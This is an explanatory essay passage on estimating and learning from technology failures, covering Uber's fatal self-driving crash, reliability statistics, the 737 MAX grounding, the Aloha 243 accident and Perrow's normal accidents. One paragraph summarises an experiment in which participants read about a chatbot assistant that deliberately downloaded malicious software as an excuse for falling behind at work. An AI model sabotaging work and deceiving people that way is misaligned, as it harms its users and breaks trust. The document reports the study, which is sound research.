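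Seven to 1 is substantial evidence that the cars were ten times worse, but the probability that they were also depends on what one believed before the crash. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put that probability at 88 per cent, while someone who had favoured "equal to humans" by 10 to 1 should put it at 42 per cent.

The gamma formula's estimate also depends on the prior. Two officials might both have expected Uber's cars to match human drivers, the first as confidently as if she had watched 100 million miles of self-driving and the second as if he had watched only 1 million. After the crash, the first would estimate a rate 1.8 times the human one, and the second 21 times. They could agree on every fact about Tempe and still want different policies. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn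 that people often choose a complete prior for mathematical convenience, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. They recommend stating only what one can defend, such as "80 per cent confident that the rate is below this level", and then using the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

The human rate may also be a poor comparison. It covers motorways, snowstorms and drunk drivers, whereas Uber's cars in Tempe avoided motorways and heavy rain, stayed below 45 miles an hour and had a trained person at the wheel. They should therefore have done better than the average driver, which makes the death look worse. But any accident looks damning if the comparison is made narrow enough afterwards. Counting only pedestrian deaths, for example, which were about a sixth of all road deaths at the time, would reduce the expected number to 0.006. That would be slightly unfair, because nobody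 would have chosen the category if the car had hit a motorcyclist.

It also matters which company had the accident. Suppose that rival companies had driven another 5 million miles without killing anyone. If all self-driving cars shared one accident rate, those miles would reduce the evidence for "ten times worse" from 7:1 to about 4:1. If each company had its own rate, we could learn almost nothing about Uber from the rivals' miles, or about the rivals from Uber's fatal accident.

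Evidence suggested that Uber's cars were worse than its competitors'. The New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, reported that Waymo's cars in California averaged nearly 5,600 miles before a driver had to take over, while Uber's were struggling to reach 13 miles in Arizona. The roads were different, and the companies may have counted differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 400-fold gap. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) likewise reported that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' for over a year.

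One part of the failure is a problem for every company that relies on a person to catch its software's mistakes. The NTSB found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for faults, and that they get worse as the system gets better, because there are fewer faults to notice. The crash was therefore strong evidence against Uber's software, fair evidence against a method of supervision that the whole industry used, and weak evidence that self-driving cars in general could not be made safe.

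### Why a clean record proves so little

If Uber's self-driving cars had covered their 3 million miles without killing anyone, that record would have been only weak evidence that they were as safe as human drivers. Cars as safe as human drivers would cover that distance without a death 96 per cent of the time, and cars with ten times the death rate would do so 70 per cent of the time. A record without deaths would therefore have favoured the first possibility over the second by only 1.4 to 1.

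*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that such cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the pace of Uber's fleet in early 2018, driving that far would have taken 66 years.

The number comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If the true accident rate is λ, the probability of no accidents in an exposure *t* is exp(−λt), which equals 5 per cent when λt is almost exactly 3. So after *t* miles with no accidents, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*t*. Kalra and Paddock used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. By the same rule, a delivery robot company that has made 20,000 deliveries without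 an injury has shown only that its rate is probably below 15 injuries per 100,000 deliveries, three times the rate assumed earlier for cars and mopeds.

A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. A moratorium until road tests prove the cars safe could therefore last for decades, and a company is mistaken if it says a few million miles have proved its cars safe.

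Evidence from outside the road test can reduce the number of test miles needed, but only to the extent that it gives good reason for confidence in the car's safety. Zhao and colleagues would count checks on a car's design, such as verifying a simple backup system by conventional engineering methods. By their formula, an assessor who was already 90 per cent confident that a car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need about 69 million death-free miles to reach 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who began at 10 per cent would need about 480 million.

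All these calculations assume a constant rate, but the companies' engineers are working to lower it. Uber's 3 million miles covered many versions of its software. A major update or a move to a new city can change the rate, and nobody knows in advance how much of the old record will still apply.

### One fault in every car

Human drivers differ, so one driver's inattention is poor evidence about another's. When a driver runs someone over, the police do not take every other driver off the road. But the Volvo that killed Herzberg ran the same system as the other 2017 Volvos in Uber's test fleet, so they all had the same fault before the crash and would probably have made the same errors in the same situation.

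If a company has 200 delivery robots, each with a 1 per cent chance of carrying a dangerous fault, it should expect two faulty robots, whether the faults are independent, like bad welds, or come from shared software. Independent faults will almost never affect all 200 robots, but with shared software there is a 1 per cent chance that every robot has the fault and a 99 per cent chance that none does. Once an inspector has found the fault in one robot, she should therefore expect about two more cases among the others if faults are independent, and 199 more if the fault is in the software.

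Because the robots share software, one accident justifies halting the whole fleet, which might seem an overreaction if the machines were independent. A single update can also repair every robot, or break them all if the update is bad. Investigators can pool the fleet's experience too. Uber's cars had completed the 11.2-mile crash route about 50,000 times before the night of the accident. Those laps total about 560,000 miles, with many chances to notice what the software did when people crossed the road in the wrong place.

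### The warnings before an accident

Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. When accidents follow the Poisson model, an estimate based on *k* events is typically off by about 1/√*k* of its size. With one death the error is as large as the estimate, and with 100 near misses it is 10 per cent of the estimate. A company that records near misses can therefore learn within weeks what would take years to learn from deaths.

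Uber had plenty of evidence of the danger before the fatal crash. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. On the previous lap, the operator in the crash had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened because nobody was crossing. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones.

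Five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller warned several executives by email that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", with a collision every 15,000 miles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). He asked for a review of the programme and better training for the human drivers. That rate would mean about 200 collisions in 3 million miles, but Uber's records showed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, probably because the two counts cover different things.

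The 37 incidents also show why near misses need to be sorted by cause before they are counted. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, usually from behind. Studying those crashes might never have revealed that the software did not account for jaywalkers. Near misses improve an estimate of deaths only if they have the same causes as the deaths and the ratio between the two stays roughly stable. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a decline in how often drivers take over from the computer is no basis for a claim of safety. A company can lower that figure by telling its drivers to intervene less.

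### How people react when a machine errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that participants lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake. In its experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or to those of a human. Those who had first watched the algorithm forecast, mistakes included, trusted it less than those who had not, and were less likely to choose it over a human who forecast worse. This was true even of participants who had watched the algorithm beat the human.

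That is an error, because the participants had seen the comparison and chose against it with their own money at stake. But it doesn't show a general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. They also acknowledge the earlier finding that people turn away from an algorithm once they have seen it fail. The two results are consistent if people expect machines to be nearly perfect and are then unusually disappointed. A sense of control seems to help. Dietvorst (2020) reports in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts slightly.

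A dispute over a ban usually depends on how far people hold one machine's failure against all the others. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, who read about mistakes made by an AI system or by a person in government work such as allocating benefits. Participants generalised the AI's failure to other AI systems more broadly than the person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to the habit of seeing outsiders as all alike.

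A later pair of experiments confirmed this only in part. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 Americans read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. Others read about an assistant who behaved normally. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

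In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time the misconduct damaged the reputation of AIs but not that of humans. Manoli and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change explains the different result. Their story was also about sabotage, and people may generalise less from an accident.

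The updating formula predicts some of this pattern even without prejudice against machines. People have met thousands of humans, so they have a very strong prior about humans in general, and one bad assistant should not change it. Most people know far less about AI systems, so their *b* is smaller and they should change their minds more. AI systems also share code, training data and suppliers to a degree that benefits clerks do not. To show an overreaction, an experiment would have to establish how much participants should have generalised, and then show that they went further. The forecasting experiments come close to this because participants could see the algorithm's record. The experiments on generalising show that people treat AI and humans differently, which may be partly sensible.

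People can also draw the wrong general conclusion from an accident. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people judge AI by what humans find easy. When an AI fails at an easy task, they infer too much about its performance elsewhere, and when it succeeds at a hard one, they are too impressed. Uber's car picked up a woman pushing a bicycle under streetlights on its radar from 350 feet away, but failed to recognise her. Because nearly any sober driver watching the road would have recognised her, it was natural to conclude that the car could hardly see at all. The accident supported a narrower conclusion that was more worrying for pedestrians in Tempe: every car with that software was likely to mishandle people who crossed where its designers had not expected them.

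### When one failure counts against the rest

Generalising from one machine to another is justified to the extent that they share whatever caused the failure. The cause may be code, a sensor or a way of supervising the machines, and companies with no software in common may supervise them the same way. Until investigators find the cause, a city has some reason to halt more machines than will eventually prove necessary, provided that the halt is short. Arizona's order named only Uber. Given what reporters had already found out about Uber's cars, it was defensible to guess that the software problem was specific to Uber, but the order did not cover any other company that relied on a bored employee to watch the road.

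Researchers can settle such questions with track tests and simulations instead of waiting for more deaths. Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, restaged the Tempe crash on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle and a standard Volvo of the same model with its factory braking switched on. The car avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path and found that the factory system would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the track test also showed that an ordinary production car could already brake for a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, which Uber's car had failed to do.

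Arizona could have asked every company testing in the state to drive its cars toward the same dummy. Within weeks, that would have shown whether only Uber's cars had the fault, which millions of miles of ordinary driving might not have revealed. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, the state still had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before letting it test.

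## When repair makes a system safer

Uber's engineers could repair their software after the Tempe crash because the car had recorded what it detected and planned in the seconds before impact. In those records they found the discarded positions and the one-second delay, and they changed both.

Learning from failure takes more than good records. The failures have to be small enough to survive and frequent enough for engineers to see them early. People have to report them, and engineers have to be able to trace each one to a cause. The repair also has to stop the failure from recurring, which some of Waymo's later software fixes did not do. A company whose delivery robots bump into a bin once a week meets most of these conditions if it logs every bump and employs people to read the logs. However good its engineers are, it probably doesn't meet them if staff lose a bonus for every collision they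 report.

### Trial and error

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a similar way of reforming societies in the 1940s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time, see what happens and adjust. He compared this to engineers refining a machine through small changes to an existing model. He opposed rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint because nobody can foresee all the effects of so large a change. In a passage quoted on the economics website Econlib, he adds that a piecemeal engineer avoids reforms so complex that he can no longer "disentangle causes and effects".

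A council following Popper might allow 20 robots on three streets. If it instead allowed 200 robots and redesigned the crossings in the same month, it could not tell which change had caused a rise in injuries.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the corresponding argument for technology. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Four days later, in a letter headed *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand for a guarantee against mistakes before anyone tries anything new. Nobody can give such a guarantee, he argued, because it would mean ruling out one imagined harm after another, and the steam engine would never have met that standard. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people have seen the first ones fail, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

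Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, the ability to recover from harm nobody expected. He wanted society to use both, guarding in advance against the most likely or most dangerous harms and keeping enough variety to cope with the rest. He said he would limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy supply, because a fault in it would then leave the country with nothing to fall back on. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, he also accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

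His argument depends heavily on that exception. Three Mile Island fits it fairly well, because the containment building held and the industry could retrain its operators afterwards. But nobody had chosen the size of that accident. Trial and error is a good policy when the people running the trial can limit the size of the error, and Wildavsky says little in his letter about how to tell in advance whether they can.

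People who make changes in small steps can also learn the wrong lesson from them. The Econlib essay blames piecemeal reform for America's health-care system, in which each new policy patched a problem that an earlier one had created. It borrows the writer David Epstein's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same, and "wicked" ones, where feedback may be late, missing or misleading. When robots hit bins, their owner gets quick and accurate feedback. But if the robots make some elderly residents afraid to go out, the company won't see that in its logs, which will only show fewer obstacles.

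### A limit on the remaining danger

Where the conditions for learning do hold, we can calculate how unreliable a repaired system could still be. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive this worst-case limit for software from just the number of faults it had at the start and how long people have used it.

Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of *r* per mile, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it causes no failure in *T* miles, and therefore survives, is

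exp(−rT)

The fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* miles is its own rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there:

r × exp(−rT)

If *r* is large, the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. If *r* is tiny, the fault probably remains but hardly ever matters. The worst value lies in between, and calculus finds it by setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero:

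(1 − rT) × exp(−rT) = 0

This gives *r* = 1/*T*. The most troublesome fault is one that would cause, on average, exactly one failure over the distance already driven. Putting that value back into the formula gives a contribution of 1/(*eT*). No fault can contribute more than that, whatever its rate, so *N* faults contribute at most

N / (eT)

The table shows how four different faults would fare in a fleet that has driven 100 million miles.

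| The fault causes one failure every | Chance that it survives | Expected failures per trillion further miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 0.005% | 5 |
| 100 million miles | 37% | 3,679 |
| 1 billion miles | 90% | 905 |
| 10 billion miles | 99% | 99 |

If the fleet's software began with 1,000 faults, the limit is 1,000 divided by 2.718 × 100 million, or about one failure per 270,000 miles. A failure need not be a crash, but if every failure killed someone, the fleet would have to drive about 34 billion miles before the limit fell to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The limit falls only in inverse proportion to *T*, so guaranteeing a rate ten times lower takes ten times the driving.

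The true failure rate is usually lower than the limit, which assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread over five orders of magnitude, the limit is about four times the true rate. They also compared the limit with real failure records. A telephone switching system, which they assumed to have 175 faults, sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as in the worst case. Its reliability sometimes worsened after long use, apparently because new installations used the software in new ways.

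Those dips occur because one of the formula's assumptions is false. The formula assumes that engineers repair each fault perfectly at its first failure, that conditions of use stay the same, and that repairs neither add faults nor alter the remaining ones. Bishop and Bloomfield work out what happens when some of these assumptions are false. If engineers need five failures to find each cause, the limit on the failure rate is five times as high, or one failure per 54,000 miles in the example. If people use the system in several different ways, the limit holds again once they have used it long enough in each way.

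When a repair introduces a new fault, only the miles driven since the repair have tested it. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that this makes little difference in the long run, but it can be dangerous in the short run. If a repair adds a fault after 99 million miles, that fault has had one million miles of testing by the time the fleet reaches 100 million. It could then contribute as much to the failure rate as 100 of the original faults, and ten such repairs would double the limit on that rate.

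### Retrained AI models

Several of these assumptions fail when engineers repair an AI model by training it further, as they often do. A programmer can correct an ordinary program by changing a few lines, but retraining adjusts numbers that affect much of what the model does. Fixing one failure may therefore make another more likely, or bring back a fault that engineers thought they had removed. Conditions of use also change as people give the model new tasks, and some users deliberately search for inputs that break it. A wrong answer that reads well may go unnoticed, and then engineers can't repair the fault at its first failure. It's also unclear what *N* would be, because nobody can list a neural network's faults separately.

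If each retrained model counted as a new system, *T* would reset to zero with every release. For a fleet with 1,000 faults and a new model every million miles, the limit would then never fall below one failure per 2,700 miles.

That is probably too gloomy. A retrained model usually keeps much of its predecessor's behaviour, and engineers can run it on every recorded failure before they release it. They can also make some repairs outside the model, with ordinary software that caps a robot's speed or blocks an agent's access to a network. The formula suits that software much better. But a company that cites its total mileage across all versions of a model should have to show that each retraining preserved what was learned from the earlier miles.

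### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known recent case of a halt that ended in a repair. Airlines began flying it in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without pilot input.

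The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle at which air met the wings, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that a crew would recognise the symptoms as a familiar trim problem and respond within seconds.

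On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Their written report did not mention switching it off. The next morning, the same aircraft left Jakarta with another crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on new software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346. Its pilots had switched off the trim, but they were flying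 too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA had chosen to correct the problem without halting flights, and its interim correction relied on pilots to catch the software's mistake, much as Uber had relied on its operator. The case also met few of the conditions for learning safely. All the failures were enormous except the one on 28 October, and the report on that one was incomplete.

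China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage pointed to a common cause. The FAA called its decision an "Emergency Order of Prohibition". The order gave no date on which flights could resume, but it was a prohibition with a condition for ending it, and therefore in effect a suspension. The MAX could return once the FAA was satisfied that it was safe. In March 2019 nobody could have turned that into a precise test, because investigators did not yet know everything that had gone wrong. The FAA worked out the details during the halt, and on 18 November 2020 it lifted the order and published the repairs it required:

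- MCAS had to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagreed.
- It could act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never so strongly that pilots could not overcome it with the control column.
- Airlines had to install a warning for disagreeing sensors, separate some of the trim wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight with each stored aircraft.
- Pilots had to practise in a simulator, which Boeing had promised airlines they would not need.

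Regulators took very different lengths of time to accept the same repair to the MAX. The plane resumed passenger flights in December 2020, European regulators approved it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights only in January 2023.

Regulators grounded every MAX, since every MAX had MCAS, but let thousands of older 737s without it keep flying. Most passengers who would have taken a MAX could take another airliner, so the grounding led few of them to travel in a more dangerous way. The repair appears to have worked. The MAX fleet had two MCAS crashes in under two years when it numbered fewer than 400 aircraft, and it has had none since 2020, though it is now several times larger.

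### The roof of Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Boeing could have foreseen the danger of relying on one sensor. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues that some accidents come from mistakes that careful engineers could not have recognised in time. His main example, in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, also involves a 737 (Downer, 2010).

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had fallen to her death.

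Boeing's engineers had expected cracks, so they divided the skin into ten-inch panels bordered by "tear straps". The straps were supposed to turn a spreading crack so that the metal flapped open and released the pressure harmlessly. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, roughly what a broken engine blade might cause. Boeing tested it by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the straps worked. It also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks.

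That fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, but the aircraft in Hawaii had been in service in warm salt air since 1969, and its metal sheets had not bonded properly. Salt water seeped between the sheets, corroded the metal and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks grew beside neighbouring rivets until they suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop. Engineers had known about such cracks but believed inspectors would find them long before they became dangerous.

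Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turned out to be false. Testing cannot rule such accidents out, because every test leaves out something about the world, and engineers decide what to leave out using the same beliefs they are testing. Unlike Perrow's system accidents, which come from freak combinations of small failures and seldom recur, an epistemic accident is likely to recur until somebody corrects the belief. In 1954, metal fatigue brought down two Comets, the first jet airliners, within four months. The first plane fell into the sea and investigators could not find the cause, so the second crashed for the same reason.

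This makes epistemic accidents unusually instructive. After the Aloha accident, the industry revised its understanding of metal fatigue and changed its inspections. These changes mostly worked, though in 2011 a Southwest Airlines 737 tore open along a similar joint, leaving a hole about five feet long but killing nobody.

### How airliners became reliable

In 1929, commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. In a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

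Testing alone cannot explain the improvement. As Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox*, regulators commonly require a critical part of an airliner to run for a billion hours, on average, between failures. A single test of that length would take more than 114,000 years. Manufacturers therefore install backups and multiply the probabilities of failure. If a component and its backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, both should fail together only once in 100 million. But this calculation is valid only if the two fail independently, and salt water, for example, may corrode both. Airliners have still proved about as reliable as the calculations predict, even though this reasoning implies that nobody should be able to build one that reliable, or know that they had.

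Downer's explanation, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, is that the industry learned from its crashes. To do this, companies paid for thorough investigations of accidents and close calls, and accepted findings that they were at fault. They also kept their designs much the same for decades, passing up new materials and layouts that promised an advantage, so that what they had learned from an old aircraft still applied to a new one. They were slow to replace aluminium with composites, for example, because they knew from long experience how aluminium fails. In 1980, the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft takes "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

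Bishop and Bloomfield's formula supports this patience. A stable design keeps adding to its operating time *T*, while a new one introduces new faults and has little operating experience. Each tenfold gain in reliability then takes about ten times as much flying, which an industry with thousands of similar aircraft can eventually supply.

Few other industries can learn from accidents the way the airliner industry did. Downer argues that reactors are too few and too varied to build up enough experience, and that a nuclear industry that needed decades of accidents to become safe would not be tolerable. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends these doubts to other technologies that must not fail, such as the systems behind nuclear deterrence. Manufacturers of delivery robots can learn from accidents, though some people will be bruised and occasionally someone will break a hip.

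Downer's example from biology is less secure. In the 1990s, a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it would turn plant waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon added the resulting sludge to soil, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. American regulators' standard tests used sterile soil, which would have hidden the problem. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) considers it plausible that a field trial could have released a bacterium that ruined crops around the world. The lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, had told a New Zealand inquiry the same thing, but critics objected that she had gone beyond her evidence, and she withdrew a claim that regulators had already approved field trials. The dead wheat is some evidence of danger, but it does not show that the bacterium would have survived and spread outdoors. The tests were inadequate either way, and if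 the worst had happened, regulators would have learned too late that they needed to test in living soil.

### Doubts about Downer's account

Someone foresaw many of the accidents that look unforeseeable. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* observes that after air and space disasters, well-placed people often know almost at once what went wrong, and some had warned of it. This objection applies even to Aloha. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance, and a passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but told nobody. Downer replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight, because working aircraft are full of small irregularities that never matter. That is a fair answer about a crack but would be a poor one about MCAS, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

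Downer does not class the MAX crashes as epistemic accidents. He considers them avoidable, like the loss of a door plug from another MAX in January 2024, which apparently happened because somebody had not fitted the bolts. He also accepts that most accidents may have ordinary organisational causes, and that he has no simple rule for telling which ones do. A company could therefore claim that an accident was epistemic whenever its tests had missed something. Downer says his argument would hold even if Aloha were a bad example, because some well-founded beliefs are bound to be false. That is persuasive, but it proves only that epistemic accidents exist. A regulator deciding whether to allow a technology needs to know how common they will be, which the argument does not estimate.

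Some historians of engineering think this kind of doubt matters little in practice. Walter Vincenti held that engineers seek what is useful more than what is true, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees that this is true of most technology, but he is concerned with machines that have to work nearly all the time, for which a belief that is almost right may not be good enough.

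It is also hard to show that stable designs made flying safer, because so much else changed. Pilots got simulators, radar and systems that warned them of high ground, and jet engines replaced less reliable piston engines. Perrow counted exotic new materials among the causes of aviation's safety. Boeing's 787, whose airframe is about half composite by weight, entered service in 2011 and went ten years without a crash, which suggests that a big change in materials can go well. But the 787 also had new lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had predicted that one would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and it happened twice in the fleet's first 52,000. Regulators grounded the 787 for three months in 2013 until Boeing had redesigned the battery's housing. The 787 supports Downer's view that new technology brings surprises, but not the idea that an industry has to avoid it for decades.

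Keeping an old design can also be dangerous. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, compares Popper's piecemeal reformer to a climber who only steps uphill and so stops at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. Boeing was in a similar position with the 737, whose low-slung airframe dates from the 1960s. The company fitted it with new engines instead of designing a new aircraft, and wrote MCAS so that the plane would handle like the 737s pilots already knew. Regulators scrutinise a modified design less than a new one, and Downer notes that no rule can define exactly when a modification is large enough to count as new. A new airliner would not have needed MCAS, but it would also have had much less of the experience that made the older 737s safe.

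## Faults that repair may not remove

Boeing could repair MCAS because investigators had traced both crashes to it. Charles Perrow worried more about accidents with no single cause. Every part that fails in such an accident may be easy to fix, but fixing them all may leave the system nearly as dangerous as before, because the next accident will come from a different combination of parts.

### Complexity and coupling

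Perrow's theory, which he published in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, depends on two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, two or more failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot at first understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part quickly affects the others, and operators have little time to stop, wait or try something else. Perrow's own summary, *Accidents, Normal*, argues roughly as follows:

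1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so parts, procedures and operators will sometimes fail.
2. People therefore add safeguards, such as backups and alarms.
3. In a complex system, a few small failures will occasionally interact in a way that defeats the safeguards.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
5. Such a system will therefore have an accident eventually, even if its owners do nothing seriously wrong.

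Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable, though they may be very rare. Complexity or tight coupling alone is less of a problem. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks, people can't hold back the water but can easily see what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone else can take the class. Perrow rated nuclear power plants as close to the extreme in both complexity and tight coupling.

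### Three Mile Island

His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Piccard's *Book Review Normal Accidents* (2011), written for a university course, describes four failures, all within the first 13 seconds:

1. Two pumps stopped in the circuit that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling water, probably because about a cup of leaked water had caused a false signal.
2. Emergency pumps started, but workers had closed the valves in their pipes during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators.
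3. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel went on producing heat. The pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel seemed to show that this valve had closed. It showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. Other instruments made it look as if the system was about to overfill, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and made matters worse. Over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

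According to *Accidents, Normal*, three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Engineers could have repaired each one, but that would have dealt with only one combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single failures and about 41 billion possible combinations of four. Nearly all are harmless, but nobody can test enough of them to find the dangerous ones.

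Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because a safeguard is another part that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee insisted on adding a zirconium sheet. The coolant tore the sheet loose, the sheet blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted. Backups can also make people overconfident. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because its joints had a second seal in case the first one failed. When the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too.

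### Abandon, restrict or tolerate

Perrow did not want to ban every complex and tightly coupled system. He placed technologies on a chart with two axes, one for their potential for catastrophe and the other for the cost of the alternatives, and divided it into three regions. Piccard gives these examples:

| Perrow's advice | Where it applies | What he placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential for catastrophe, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
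| Restrict | Somewhat less potential for catastrophe, or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential for catastrophe, very costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, road safety |

Chemical plants are complex, tightly coupled and sometimes deadly, but Perrow put them in the mildest category. His book appeared in 1984, and that December gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Perrow later wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents. He thought people could have avoided all four, and he blamed such accidents partly on production pressure and on investigations that look no further than the operator.

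This makes the theory of complexity and coupling less useful for deciding on a ban. If the worst disasters since 1984 came from ordinary mistakes, a regulator needs to know how often people make them, which the theory doesn't cover. The chart is more useful because its measure of catastrophe includes both kinds of accident.

Perrow also accepted that people can sometimes redesign a dangerous system instead of abandoning it, by making its parts interact less or giving operators more time. In *Accidents, Normal* he observed that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so, and that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants "highly reliable". After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) was less hopeful and wrote that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist". The two statements are compatible, since a redesign that may arrive in 30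 years doesn't protect anyone now. The possibility of redesign is a reason to continue research on new reactors while shutting down the old ones.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reached a more optimistic conclusion by studying organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as American air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations make safety a high priority, keep their technical processes stable and pay close attention to small problems. In a crisis, their front-line workers may depart from the rules.

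Perrow doubted that an organisation could manage a system that was both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires quick orders from the centre, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, and it is hard to organise for both.

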